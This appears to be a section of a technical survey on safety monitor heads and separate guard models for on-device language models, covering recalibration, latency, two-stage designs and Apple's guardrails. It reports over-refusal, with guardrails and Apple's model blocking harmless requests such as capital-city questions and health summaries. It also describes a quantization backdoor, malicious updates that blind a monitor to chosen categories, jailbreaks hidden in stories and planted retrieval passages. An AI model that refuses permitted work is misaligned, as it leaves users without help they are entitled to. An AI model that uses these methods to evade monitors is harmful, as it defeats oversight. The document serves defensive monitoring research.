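The tests use material that the maintainer saved before the update. This includes the text of the harmless prompts used to set the threshold, since their old scores are useless without it, and a private set of labelled harmful prompts for each category the head should catch. Hidden states saved from the old model make later realignment possible.

Testers should run all the prompts through the new model in the format and runtime that will ship, using the app's exact chat template. A quick check of the raw values can rule out invalid numbers and show if the head is reading the wrong layer, which can happen when the new version has renamed or added layers.

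The most informative test is then to count how many harmless prompts reach the old threshold. If 10 of 1,000 reached it before the change, 20 or more now means that false alarms have at least doubled, and 5 or fewer means the head may have become less sensitive. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this test caught 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and wrongly flagged 11% of the rest. A check based on Duan's AUROC criteria caught 2%. Heads with a lower target false-positive rate need more prompts.

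If the count has changed, the maintainer resets the threshold and measures recall on the harmful prompts separately for each category, because an overall figure is not enough. Shire and Kim trained malicious updates that cut recall for one of three targeted categories in three of five attempts, while AUROC and the estimated false-positive rate looked normal. Testing with labelled harmful prompts from each category exposed every case, although the researchers designed this check after seeing the attack. This check matters most for models that hobbyists have fine-tuned and shared.

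If recall at the new threshold is too low, the easiest repair to try is realignment, followed by retraining on labelled prompts. Either repair requires setting the threshold again. Duan's results suggest running the full set of tests after any fine-tuning and a spot check after quantization. Duan also built a predictor that ranks heads by their risk of failing, which could save time for a company with hundreds of heads, but a developer with only one can test it directly.

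The head, its threshold and the model version belong in one package, so that a phone doesn't run a head meant for a different version of the model. This is harder when users can load their own models. In that case, an app could include the harmless prompts and use them to set the threshold on the device. Running 1,000 prompts of 50 tokens each would take about two minutes on the assumed phone, and the app could do this while the phone is charging. That would correct the rate of false alarms, but the developer still wouldn't know how many harmful requests the head misses on an untested model.

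## Measurements on phones and small computers

Most of the delays given so far were either measured on servers and workstations or calculated. Several research groups have timed guards on phones and small boards. Those guards are separate classifiers or language models, not monitor heads, but their timings can be used to check the calculated delays and as a baseline that monitor heads should improve on.

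### A prompt classifier on three phones

Nakka and colleagues built their LiteLMGuard classifier to counter an attack that relies on quantization. The attacker alters the weights of a freely available model so that it behaves safely at full precision but unsafely once quantized, then uploads it to a public repository such as Hugging Face. People who run the quantized version on their phones get a model that answers harmful questions without a jailbreak.

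A monitor head would be a risky defence here because its input is the altered model's hidden states, which the attacker may also have changed. LiteLMGuard takes only the prompt text as input, so its output doesn't depend on which model is running.

The classifier is a fine-tuned version of ELECTRA, a small pretrained text model, and has 15 million parameters. GPT-4o wrote the 2,440 training and test prompts. Each of the 61 categories of harm has 20 prompts the local model should answer and 20 it should not. ELECTRA classified 97.75% of the test prompts correctly, while six alternative designs reached between 93% and 95%.

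Nakka and colleagues then tried seven quantized models on harmful instructions from two other collections. The classifier cut unsafe answers by 87% on average. It blocked every prompt that used DeepInception, a jailbreak that hides the request inside nested fictional scenes. They also report 94% filtering accuracy, but this figure is recall, because every prompt in that test was harmful. The 2.9% false-positive rate mentioned earlier comes from prompts that GPT-4o wrote, so the rate for real users' questions could be quite different.

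A chat app on a OnePlus 12, a Pixel 8 and a Samsung S21 recorded the time just before and just after the classifier ran, so the result excludes the local model's running time. The classifier took about 135 ms on average. Averages for individual phones and prompt sets ranged from 105 to 157 ms, and the slowest prompts on the Pixel took up to about 480 ms. The study has no memory or energy measurements. By calculation, the classifier's weights would take up 30 MB at 16 bits each.

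The delay is much longer than the arithmetic alone should take. A 30-token prompt needs about 0.9 billion operations, which would take under a millisecond on the phone assumed in the earlier estimates. The app may pad every prompt to the same length before classifying it, which would also explain why plain requests took as long as jailbreaks, which wrap the same request in extra text. The software seems to matter at least as much as the chip, since the Samsung has the oldest processor of the three but was the fastest on one of the two collections. A monitor head could have similar overheads.

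### A guard for agents that operate the screen

An agent that operates a phone can cause harm with an ordinary-looking tap, such as one that confirms a payment to the wrong person. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) trained compact language models as guards that check each action before the agent carries it out. Each guard reads the current screenshot, the screen's text, the proposed action and up to three earlier steps. It then writes a brief explanation and decides whether the action would break the user's instructions and whether to block it.

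The guard also keeps a written record of what the user has authorised and what the agent has already done. Updating this record takes time, but the guard's verdicts depend on it. In one comparison, removing the record lowered the share of harmful actions that the guard recognised and blocked from 82.8% to 72.8%, and raised the share of harmless tasks that it interrupted from 20.5% to 35.7%.

Zhang and colleagues timed the guard remotely on a Qualcomm reference device with a Snapdragon 8 Elite chip. llama.cpp ran the model on the chip's neural accelerator, except for unsupported operations, which ran on the main processor. The measured time runs from the arrival of a step's input to the last token of the verdict and includes processing the screenshot. The table gives results for 4-bit weights and short explanations. A GiB is about 1.07 GB.

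| Model | Median delay per action | Reading speed | Writing speed | Peak memory of the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 4.70 s | 944 tokens/s | 30 tokens/s | 3.67 GiB |
| LFM2.5-VL-1.6B | 5.64 s | 381 tokens/s | 54 tokens/s | 1.10 GiB |

The cloud model Gemini 3.8 Flash, called from the same device, took 5.11 seconds, including the network round trip. The local guard was about as fast as the cloud model, and no screenshot left the phone. A typical task in the training data has about ten steps, so waiting for a verdict at each step would add about 50 seconds.

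The cloud model was more accurate than the Qwen guard in the table. It recognised and blocked 95.5% of harmful actions, compared with 71.4%, and interrupted 7.6% of harmless tasks, compared with 14.3%. The paper's headline figure of 76.2% is for a version with further training, which Zhang and colleagues did not time on the phone. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 reduced the share of actions recognised by at most 1.4 percentage points.

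The earlier estimates assumed that a phone running a two-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would decode 60 tokens per second and prefill 250 tokens per second. The real device decoded half as fast and prefilled almost four times as fast. The estimates therefore probably overstate decoding speed and understate prefill speed, at least for long prompts on a phone with a good accelerator.

The explanation behind those estimates, that memory limits decoding and arithmetic limits prefill, fits the measurements better. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit weights made the Qwen guard's decoding 43% faster but hardly changed its prefill speed.

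Memory use is hard to predict from the number of parameters alone. The guard's two billion 4-bit weights take up 1 GB, but its process used nearly 4 GB. A small phone might not have room for both the guard and a local model.

### A processor-first check, timed on a server

Many phones have both an ordinary processor and a neural accelerator, so a guard could settle easy cases on the processor and pass uncertain ones to the accelerator. In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) built a two-stage monitor of this kind, mainly for Chinese prompts about law and regulations. A classifier based on word counts scores each prompt on the processor. If the classifier's confidence is below 0.70, a text model with 322 million parameters, running on the accelerator, makes the decision. Chen ran the monitor on a Xeon server processor and a Huawei Ascend 910C accelerator with 64 GB of its own memory, so none of the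 timings come from an edge device.

In a live test with 130 prompts, the processor handled 123 on its own in about 39 ms each. The other seven took about 89 ms each: 39 ms on the processor, 29 ms to transfer the prompt to the accelerator and 22 ms to run the larger model there. The average across all 130 was 41.6 ms. By these figures, sending every prompt directly to the accelerator would have taken about 51 ms, so the processor stage saved only about 9 ms per prompt.

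In the same paper, Chen reports a faster average of 11.5 ms at the same threshold on a larger set of prompts, but this figure leaves out much of the processing because Chen prepared the word counts in advance. An app can't do that, since it must wait for the user to type the prompt. Retrieving similar training examples as evidence raised the word-count classifier's time to 85 ms.

The two-stage monitor classified 129 of the 130 prompts correctly and flagged none of the 48 harmless ones. By Gao's formula, 48 prompts are too few to certify even a 5% false-positive rate. The 322-million-parameter model, used alone on a larger test, flagged 1 of 238 harmless prompts.

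The classifier's accuracy fell sharply on questions outside law and regulations. On 2,100 questions from SafetyBench-ZH, a general Chinese safety test, the best version of the larger model scored 65% and flagged about 20% of the safe items. Labelling every item safe would have scored 67%. The classifier evidently learned its own field well, but an app for general conversation would need a different classifier.

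### Checking answers on a Raspberry Pi

A Raspberry Pi 5 is a single-board computer with much less computing power than a recent phone. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) used one with 16 GB of memory and active cooling to answer questions offline. For each question, the program searched 950 Wikipedia passages and put the closest matches in the prompt. The models ran in llama.cpp with 4-bit weights on the board's four processor cores. The table gives the results with three passages per question.

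| Qwen2.5 model | Answerable questions answered correctly | Median time per question | Estimated energy per question | Highest recorded memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 27% | 10 s | 77 J | 6.3 GiB |
| 3 billion parameters | 75% | 22 s | 174 J | 9.4 GiB |
| 7 billion parameters | 75% | 50 s | 399 J | 13.6 GiB |

The times include searching, reading the prompt and writing the answer. The energy estimates use the board's own power sensors and include its idle power. Memory use grew during each run, and Feretzakis and Papaspyridis did not determine how much of it came from the cache that llama.cpp keeps of earlier prompts.

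The tests covered several checks that do not use hidden states. One of them, a retrieval-score gate, refuses a question if no passage is similar enough to it. The program already searches the passages, so the gate adds almost no work, and each refusal saves the time and energy of writing an answer. The similarity score separated answerable questions from questions on subjects missing from the passages with an AUROC of 0.97. The AUROC was only 0.68 for questions on subjects that the passages covered without giving the answer. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the gate also reduced correct answers by 8 percentage points.

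Another check looks for answers that contain a citation number but no text. The smallest model gave such answers to 30% of all questions. Treating them as refusals took almost no time and lowered the error rate among the model's remaining answers from 81% to 46%. The check stopped the app from presenting empty answers as real ones, but it didn't correct any answers.

The slowest check was an entailment verifier, a separate text model that judges whether a passage supports the answer. With three passages, it took 2.1 to 2.4 seconds per answer, and its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers was between 0.50 and 0.64. Ridder and colleagues' monitor head, which did better on other data, would be a natural candidate to test on the same board.

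None of these checks can determine whether the passages are true. When Feretzakis and Papaspyridis added false passages about 30 questions that the 3-billion-parameter model had answered correctly, the model gave the planted answer to 14. The gate and verifier accepted all 14. A simple check that the answer's words appeared in a passage caught one.

The Pi results strongly support reusing the local model's work. The 1.5-billion-parameter model read 58 prompt tokens per second, so a separate guard of that size would need about 3.4 seconds and 27 joules to read a 200-token prompt. The Pi read tokens about five times as fast as it wrote them, compared with about 31 times as fast on the Snapdragon device. A guard that only reads text would therefore add more delay relative to writing time on the Pi.

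### When the average depends on who is asking

A guard's average delay can depend as much on the test prompts as on the hardware. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) placed several checks around Qwen3-4B, a model small enough for many phones. Their app screens the request, chooses how to handle it, looks for supporting documents and checks the answer before showing it.

On 400 harmful HarmBench requests, the attack success rate fell from 15.75% for the unprotected model to 0.25% with all the checks on. The average time per request also fell, from 2,465 ms to 297 ms, because the checks stop most harmful requests before the model writes anything.

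Harmless requests do not get this time saving. In one logged example, the question "What is the capital of France?" took 917 ms, while the app rejected a request about bombs in less than a millisecond. When Zhou and colleagues removed the request screen, the average time rose to 4,008 ms because more requests reached the later checks. One of those checks generates several alternative answers and compares them. These timings are useful for comparing configurations, but they do not show how long the delay would be on a phone. An app maker would also need to measure ordinary conversation separately from attacks, since most users rarely send harmful requests.

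In a separate test on 400 prompts, half of them harmful, the checks blocked 88% of the harmful prompts but also 10.5% of the harmless ones. When another experiment let the model continue after the request screen rejected a request, the share of harmful requests that the system stopped fell from 81.5% to 54.0%. A monitor head that finishes only after the app has shown the answer would have the same weakness, even if its score were accurate.

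### How server timings mislead

A guard's running time on a phone can't be calculated by scaling its time on a server by a fixed factor. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared guards for ordinary processors with guards that normally use graphics cards. The second group included Mamba-130M, a language model with 130 million parameters whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. It looks like a good candidate for a small device, but they found it "substantially slower" without a graphics card.

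The 322-million-parameter model in COGNIT-Guard took 22 ms on a data-centre accelerator, while LiteLMGuard, with about a twentieth of the parameters, took 135 ms on phones. The inputs and software differed, but scaling the server result by parameter count would have given an estimate of about 1 ms for LiteLMGuard.

In the *MobileGrail* tests, the LFM guard had fewer parameters and generated text faster than the Qwen guard on the same chip, but it took longer per action because it read its input much more slowly. With 8-bit weights and long explanations, saving the processed screenshots between steps cut the LFM guard's median delay by 56% and the Qwen guard's by 18%. A comparison without saved screenshots would have exaggerated the difference between the two guards.

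Classifiers based on word counts avoid most of these problems because they need little computation. On prompts from familiar sources, the best one Majhi and colleagues tested came within one percentage point of a fine-tuned two-billion-parameter model's F1. But on attacks from new sources, every classifier of this kind had an F1 below 43%, and they confidently marked 72% of those attacks as harmless. This is a serious problem for a monitor like COGNIT-Guard, which sends only uncertain cases to its larger model.

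### Separate guards and heads compared

The table compares these guards with heads that reuse the local model's computation. "Device" includes phones, boards and laptops, and "server" includes workstations. Memory for weights is given at 16 bits per weight unless the table lists another format.

| Monitor | Extra memory | Added delay | What it checks | Tied to one local model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
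| Linear probe, one layer | 4 KB (calculated) | About 0.1 ms per check, nearly all of it waiting (calculated) | The prompt or each token of the answer | Yes |
| Llorente-Saguer's head | A few KB (calculated) | 4 ms per prompt (measured on a device, a laptop) | The prompt | Yes |
| *AERIC* head | About 6 MB at 32 bits (calculated) | 27 ms over an answer of up to 64 tokens (measured on a server) | The answer as the model writes it | Yes |
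| LiteLMGuard | 30 MB (calculated) | 135 ms per prompt (measured on a device) | The prompt | No |
| COGNIT-Guard | 644 MB for the larger model (calculated) | 42 ms per prompt (measured on a server) | The prompt | No |
| MobileGrail, 2 billion parameters at 4 bits | 3.67 GiB (measured on a device) | 4.7 s per action (measured on a device) | Each action that an agent proposes | No |
| Entailment verifier on the Pi | Not reported | 2.1–2.4 s per answer (measured on a device) | Finished answers based on documents | No |

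The delays are for different amounts of work. MobileGrail interprets screenshots and keeps a record of what the user authorised, which no head in the table does. If the agent's model runs in the cloud, the phone has no hidden states for a head to use, so a separate guard is the only local option.

Chen lists a latency of roughly 45 to 90 ms for heads that read hidden states, because the language model must process the prompt before they can run. This delay is a fair objection to using them in a service that wants to reject prompts before they reach an expensive model. In a local app, the model has to process any prompt that isn't rejected beforehand, so most of that time is not extra. LiteLMGuard adds 135 ms whenever the app waits for its result before starting the local model.

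For checking prompts in an app with one fixed model, a head uses much less memory than a small separate classifier and is probably faster. The classifier is more useful in an app that lets people load their own models, because it works with any of them. LiteLMGuard shows that such a classifier can run on a phone with a delay that many users would accept, but it cannot detect a harmful answer to a harmless prompt.

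### The missing measurement

None of the guards in these six studies reads a local model's hidden states, so their timings do not show how much time a head would add to a model running on a phone. Llorente-Saguer's 4 ms measurement on a laptop graphics card is more relevant, but a laptop card uses different software from a phone and has its own memory.

Part of the software for a phone test already exists. The *MobileGrail* and Raspberry Pi experiments both used llama.cpp, whose evaluation callback can return the output of a chosen layer. A researcher would run the same 4-bit model on the same prompts in three ways: without a callback, with a callback that copies one hidden state and ignores it, and with a callback that also runs the head. The difference in time between the first two runs is the delay from stopping the accelerator and moving the data. The third run adds the head's own computation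 time.

The tests should time the end of the prompt separately from decoding, because a delay matters far more when it repeats for every token. At 30 tokens per second, each token takes 33 ms. The 0.1 ms stop assumed earlier would add 0.3% to that, but a 10 ms stop would add 30%, which users would notice. A single 10 ms stop at the end of the prompt would be much shorter than LiteLMGuard's 135 ms. The missing measurement is therefore unlikely to change whether a head or LiteLMGuard checks prompts faster, but it could rule out heads that score every token.

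A delay as small as 0.3% would be hard to detect. If repeated runs vary by 2%, a researcher needs about 700 runs with the head and 700 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The runs should alternate between the two configurations, because a phone without a fan slows down as it heats up, so whichever configuration ran last would otherwise look slower.

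Peak memory and energy need to be measured in the same runs. Copying a hidden state takes little energy, but repeated interruptions could keep the processor active when it would otherwise be idle. The head may therefore drain the battery more than its few thousand operations suggest.

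## Evidence from products and from two-stage monitors

Few monitor heads have a false-positive rate low enough for an app to refuse requests based on the head's score alone. In a two-stage monitor, the head checks everything and sends only suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate monitor. The best evidence for this design comes from servers, where a large language model can be the second monitor. Apple's devices run safety checks locally, but Apple doesn't say whether those checks read hidden states.

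### What the second monitor costs and what it can't recover

If the head costs $c_1$ per request, the second monitor costs $c_2$, and the head forwards a share $s$ of requests, the average cost is

$$c = c_1 + s\,c_2.$$

On the phone assumed earlier, a head takes about 0.1 ms and a guard model with a billion parameters takes 400 ms to read a 200-token prompt. If the head forwards 5% of requests to the guard, the average delay is 20.1 ms, but the forwarded requests still take about 400 ms each. The guard accounts for nearly all of that average, so at this forwarding rate even a head that took no time would only make checking 20 times faster than running the guard on every request.

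The app flags a request only if the head forwards it and the guard then flags it. If the head forwards 90% of risky requests and the guard catches 95% of those, overall recall is 85.5%. The other 10% never reach the guard, so even a perfect guard could not raise recall above 90%.

The table applies this to 100,000 requests, of which 100 are risky, under two assumptions. The first is that the head's scores follow the two bell curves from the earlier example, three standard deviations apart. The second is that the guard catches 95% of the risky requests it receives and flags 1% of the harmless ones.

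| Harmless requests forwarded | Risky requests the head drops | Risky requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Average guard time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 71 | 10 | 4 ms |
| 5% | 9 | 87 | 50 | 20 ms |
| 20% | 2 | 94 | 200 | 80 ms |
| All (no head) | 0 | 95 | 999 | 400 ms |

With 5% forwarded, about 63% of flags are correct, compared with 9% for the guard alone. The price is eight more missed requests.

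These figures are optimistic because they rest on the assumption that the two monitors' mistakes are independent. The harmless requests that reach the guard are the ones that look risky, such as questions about killing a computer process, and these are also hard for many guards to classify. If the guard wrongly flagged 10% of these harmless requests, there would be about 500 false flags and only 15% of all flags would be correct.

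An update to the local model can also change how often the head forwards requests to the guard. In the worst update described earlier, the head's false-positive rate rose from 1% to 15%, which would make the guard run about 15 times as often. A drift in the other direction would save time and battery, but the head would miss more risky requests, so a developer should track the share of requests forwarded.

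### Probes for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues tested two-stage monitoring on conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. They trained a probe on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers, using examples written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's first examples relied too much on particular words, so the researchers had it invent situations and then write messages about them in different tones, lengths and languages. They removed borderline examples and those that a word-count classifier could recognise from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

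The six test sets contain 6,461 items, including ordinary chats, tool use, medical notes and attempts to provoke harmful answers. Half the items in each set are high-stakes. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, similar to that of fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%.

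Recall was much better at false-positive rates of 20% to 40%, which McKenzie and colleagues consider acceptable when a flag only triggers a second check. Forwarding that many cases limits the compute saving to a factor of 2.5 to 5, even if the probe itself uses almost no compute. The million-fold saving mentioned earlier applies only to the probe.

GPT-4o also labelled the test items. People who checked its labels mostly agreed with them, but the researchers had left out ambiguous conversations. A second monitor would often have to settle such cases, so real traffic is probably harder than the test.

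Adding 32 labelled examples from the intended use improved the probe, and with enough of them it outperformed the 70-billion-parameter model prompted to judge each case. This comparison favours the probe, because the language models received no such extra training. The synthetic data still helped alongside 256 labelled examples, though less than with fewer. An app maker could label 32 conversations in a few hours at most.

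The researchers combined the monitors by forwarding the cases with probe scores closest to the median to the second monitor and averaging the two monitors' scores. When a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter model checked only 40% of cases, the combination performed as well as that model did when it checked all of them. A fine-tuned Gemma model with one billion parameters performed worse than the probe, but the combination of the two outperformed either alone. This result is encouraging for phones, where the second monitor has to be small.

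The median rule would fail on a phone, though. It works in these tests because half the items are high-stakes, so the median falls between the two groups. If 1 request in 1,000 is risky, the median request is an ordinary harmless one. In the bell-curve example, forwarding the 10% of requests closest to the median would send the guard only about 0.1% of the risky ones. A developer should choose fixed score limits instead.

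Handwritten prompts exposed some of the probe's weaknesses. The probe classed a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed "emergency". A second monitor could correct that mistake, but it might never receive a risky prompt if harmless context lowers the probe's score. One such prompt asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions for harassing people in the street.

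### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built their heads for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Heads trained on short prompts often failed on very long ones, and taking the highest attention-weighted average over ten tokens solved most of that problem. Known jailbreaks and conversations that turn malicious over several messages also defeated the simplest head. The table compares heads with prompted Gemini models. In the "hidden in a story" test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a narrative.

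| Monitor | Multi-message attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks hidden in a story missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 11.4% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over 10 tokens | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 14.1% |

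The better head misses fewer known jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Flash but twice as many attacks hidden in a story. Because the two have different weaknesses, combining them can help. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. A score at or below the lower one ends the check and lets the request through, a score at or above the upper one raises a flag, and Gemini decides the cases in between. Overall recall is therefore

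$$\text{recall} = P(\text{high}) + P(\text{middle})\times r_2,$$

where the probabilities are for risky requests and $r_2$ is Gemini's recall on the middle group. This design can flag obvious attacks without calling Gemini, but it also keeps the head's most confident false alarms.

Forwarding 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, although the margins of error overlap. The error measure counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The researchers also report that a combined monitor beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. If every prompt cost the same to check, that monitor could forward no more than 2% of cases. Forwarding 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as checking every prompt with Flash, so the two figures probably describe different settings.

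Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the "successful deployment" of misuse probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. This is direct evidence that a company considers such heads practical. However, the researchers give no detection or false-alarm rates from live use, and they say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

Both sets of experiments concern servers. The arithmetic and the need to train and test on varied prompts also apply to devices, but the savings may not. A server can use one large guard model to check suspicious cases from thousands of users, whereas a phone has to store a guard for one person, who may need it once a day. A phone also cannot run a second monitor as strong as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The one-billion-parameter Gemma model is closer to what a phone could run, but it was paired with a probe on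 a 70-billion-parameter model.

### What Apple documents about its guardrails

Apple's Foundation Models framework lets apps use the roughly three-billion-parameter language model built into Apple's operating systems. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) describes "guardrails trained by Apple" that check the model's input and output. The input includes the developer's instructions, the user's prompt and calls to outside tools. When a guardrail blocks something, the app receives an error that its code can handle.

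In June 2026, Apple said that it uses "language-specific guardrail models". The wording suggests separate guard models, but Apple does not describe their inputs. In *Error with guardrailViolation and underlyingErrors*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer posted an error message about a missing file called "instruct_300m.safety". The name may refer to a guard with 300 million parameters, but this is a guess because Apple does not explain it in the thread. The weights of a guard that size would take up 150 MB at 4 bits, and the assumed phone would need about 120 ms to read a 200-token prompt with it.

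Apple compares its safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. The layers include the guardrails, the developer's instructions to the model, and the developer's own checks, such as a list of banned words or a trained classifier. Suppose two independent checks each have 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. If either can block a request, as in Apple's layers, recall rises to 96% and the false-positive rate to about 2%. A two-stage monitor blocks a request only when both checks agree, which lowers recall to 64% and the false-positive rate to 0.01%.

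Apple has tried to reduce false alarms. Apple's *Foundation Models updates* (2026) lists guardrail changes in February 2026, with iOS 26.4, intended to block harmless content less often. Apple's *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) promises further improvements in iOS 27. Both releases also changed the language model, and Apple tells developers to retest their prompts after such changes.

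### Harmless requests that developers say were blocked

Posts on Apple's developer forum show how a guard can fail in real apps, but not how often, because developers rarely post about requests that work and many of the posts concern test versions of the operating system.

Names and topics seem to trigger some blocks. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, one developer found that an iOS 26 test version blocked questions about the capitals of real countries, including France, but answered the same questions about Gondor and Westeros. The next test version answered both. During testing of iOS 27, another developer reported in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* that "Tell me about Judd Trump", a request about a professional snooker player, triggered the guardrail. These cases resemble the benchmark experiments' false alarms on harmless questions that contain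 alarming words.

Apple offers a more permissive setting for tasks such as summarising news. It solved the snooker problem when the app asked for plain text, but made no difference when the app used guided generation, in which the model fills in a data structure the developer has defined. An Apple employee also said that the user's language and region settings affect the guardrails, so a developer who tests in one country may not see the blocks that users get in another.

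A developer in *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3* reported that the same prompt sometimes passed and sometimes failed. This may be because the guardrails also check the answer, which can differ each time. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, the maker of a published app reported that requests that used to work began failing around the release of iOS 26.5.

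A guard may block a request without having assessed its text. The first developer in *Error with guardrailViolation and underlyingErrors* asked the model to extract the time from "Go to gym at 7PM" and received a message that the prompt might be unsafe. Apple replied in that thread that the device was missing some files it needed, and called this a bug. Blocking when the guard cannot run is safer than letting everything through, but the app should report a technical fault instead of telling users that their request was unsafe.

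The language model can also refuse a request that the guardrails have passed. In the thread *Foundation Models*, the maker of a health app reported that summaries of users' own glucose and menstrual cycle data stopped working in a test version of iOS 27. The error was a refusal by the model, and the permissive guardrail setting did not help. Developers in *Plenty of LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.refusal errors after 26.4 update* reported similar refusals after the iOS 26.4 update. One of them had asked only for a true-or-false answer.

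A developer needs to log these two kinds of failure separately, because adjusting a guard's threshold cannot stop the model from refusing. In *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, an Apple engineer said code can catch refusals only when the app uses guided generation. In plain text, code can't always distinguish a refusal from an answer. The engineer also warned that the model's explanation for refusing is not a reliable error message.

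### A second stage without the cloud

An app that keeps its data on the device has three main ways to handle a suspicious case: load a guard model, ask the user, or abstain (decline to answer or act).

Loading a guard only when the head forwards something saves memory, but the phone then has to copy the guard from storage. At an assumed 2 GB per second, a 500 MB guard takes 250 ms to load and another 400 ms to read a 200-token prompt. With 5% of requests forwarded, the average delay is about 33 ms, but users whose requests are forwarded wait about 650 ms. Apple's largest on-device model keeps most of its 20 billion parameters in storage and loads a selection for each prompt, because Apple found storage too slow for swapping parameters at every token. A guard loaded on demand is therefore better suited to checking a prompt or a finished answer than each new token.

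Since June 2026, Apple's framework has been able to run other local models, so an app could use Apple's model for answers and another developer's small open model as the guard. The phone must still either hold both in memory or unload one before running the other.

The local model could also judge the case itself, which needs no second set of weights. McKenzie and colleagues found that prompted models often refused to judge sensitive text. They avoided this by giving each model two possible verdicts and comparing how likely it was to write each one:

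$$p_{\text{risky}} = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{risky}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{risky}}}+e^{\ell_{\text{safe}}}},$$

where $\ell$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that verdict. The method needs a runtime that returns token probabilities. Small models may still judge badly, since the probes in that study beat the one-billion-parameter models.

Developers have tried simpler versions with Apple's model. One post on the blog NatashaTheRobot describes an app that checks the user's request while the model writes a study plan, and hides the plan if the request fails the check. The writer found the check was often wrong. Running both tasks at once also saves less time on a phone than on a server, because they compete for the same memory and processor.

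A model with its own guardrails can work poorly as a monitor for dangerous text. In *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, a developer describes an app that asks Apple's model whether a user is in deep distress, so that it can show crisis resources. The guardrails often blocked the check, so the app received no answer. An app that uses a guarded model this way needs a fallback that shows the resources when the check fails.

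Asking the user takes almost no computation and works best when the user knows the answer. An app can ask "This email includes a home address. Send it anyway?" and rely on the reply. Asking whether someone owns the car they want to unlock is less useful, because a thief can lie. In the earlier table, forwarding 5% of harmless requests means that 98% of the questions go to people with harmless requests. Someone who sends 20 requests a day would see about one question a day and might soon start approving them without reading.

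Abstaining is the simplest choice, but it turns every false alarm into a refusal. A head that forwards 5% of harmless requests to a guard would need a stricter threshold if the app refused those requests instead. Even if the app refused only 1% of harmless requests, someone who sends 20 a day would get a refusal about every five days. Apple advises apps to explain that they can't process a request and, where possible, to offer alternatives. Its Image Playground app lets people undo the prompt that caused the error. If the user did not start the task, as with an automatic suggestion, Apple says the app can ignore the error.

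When a model's answer may be false, the app can look for a source before declining to answer. Apple likewise suggests putting verified information in the prompt, and tells developers not to rely on its on-device model for facts unless they have checked that it is accurate on the subject.
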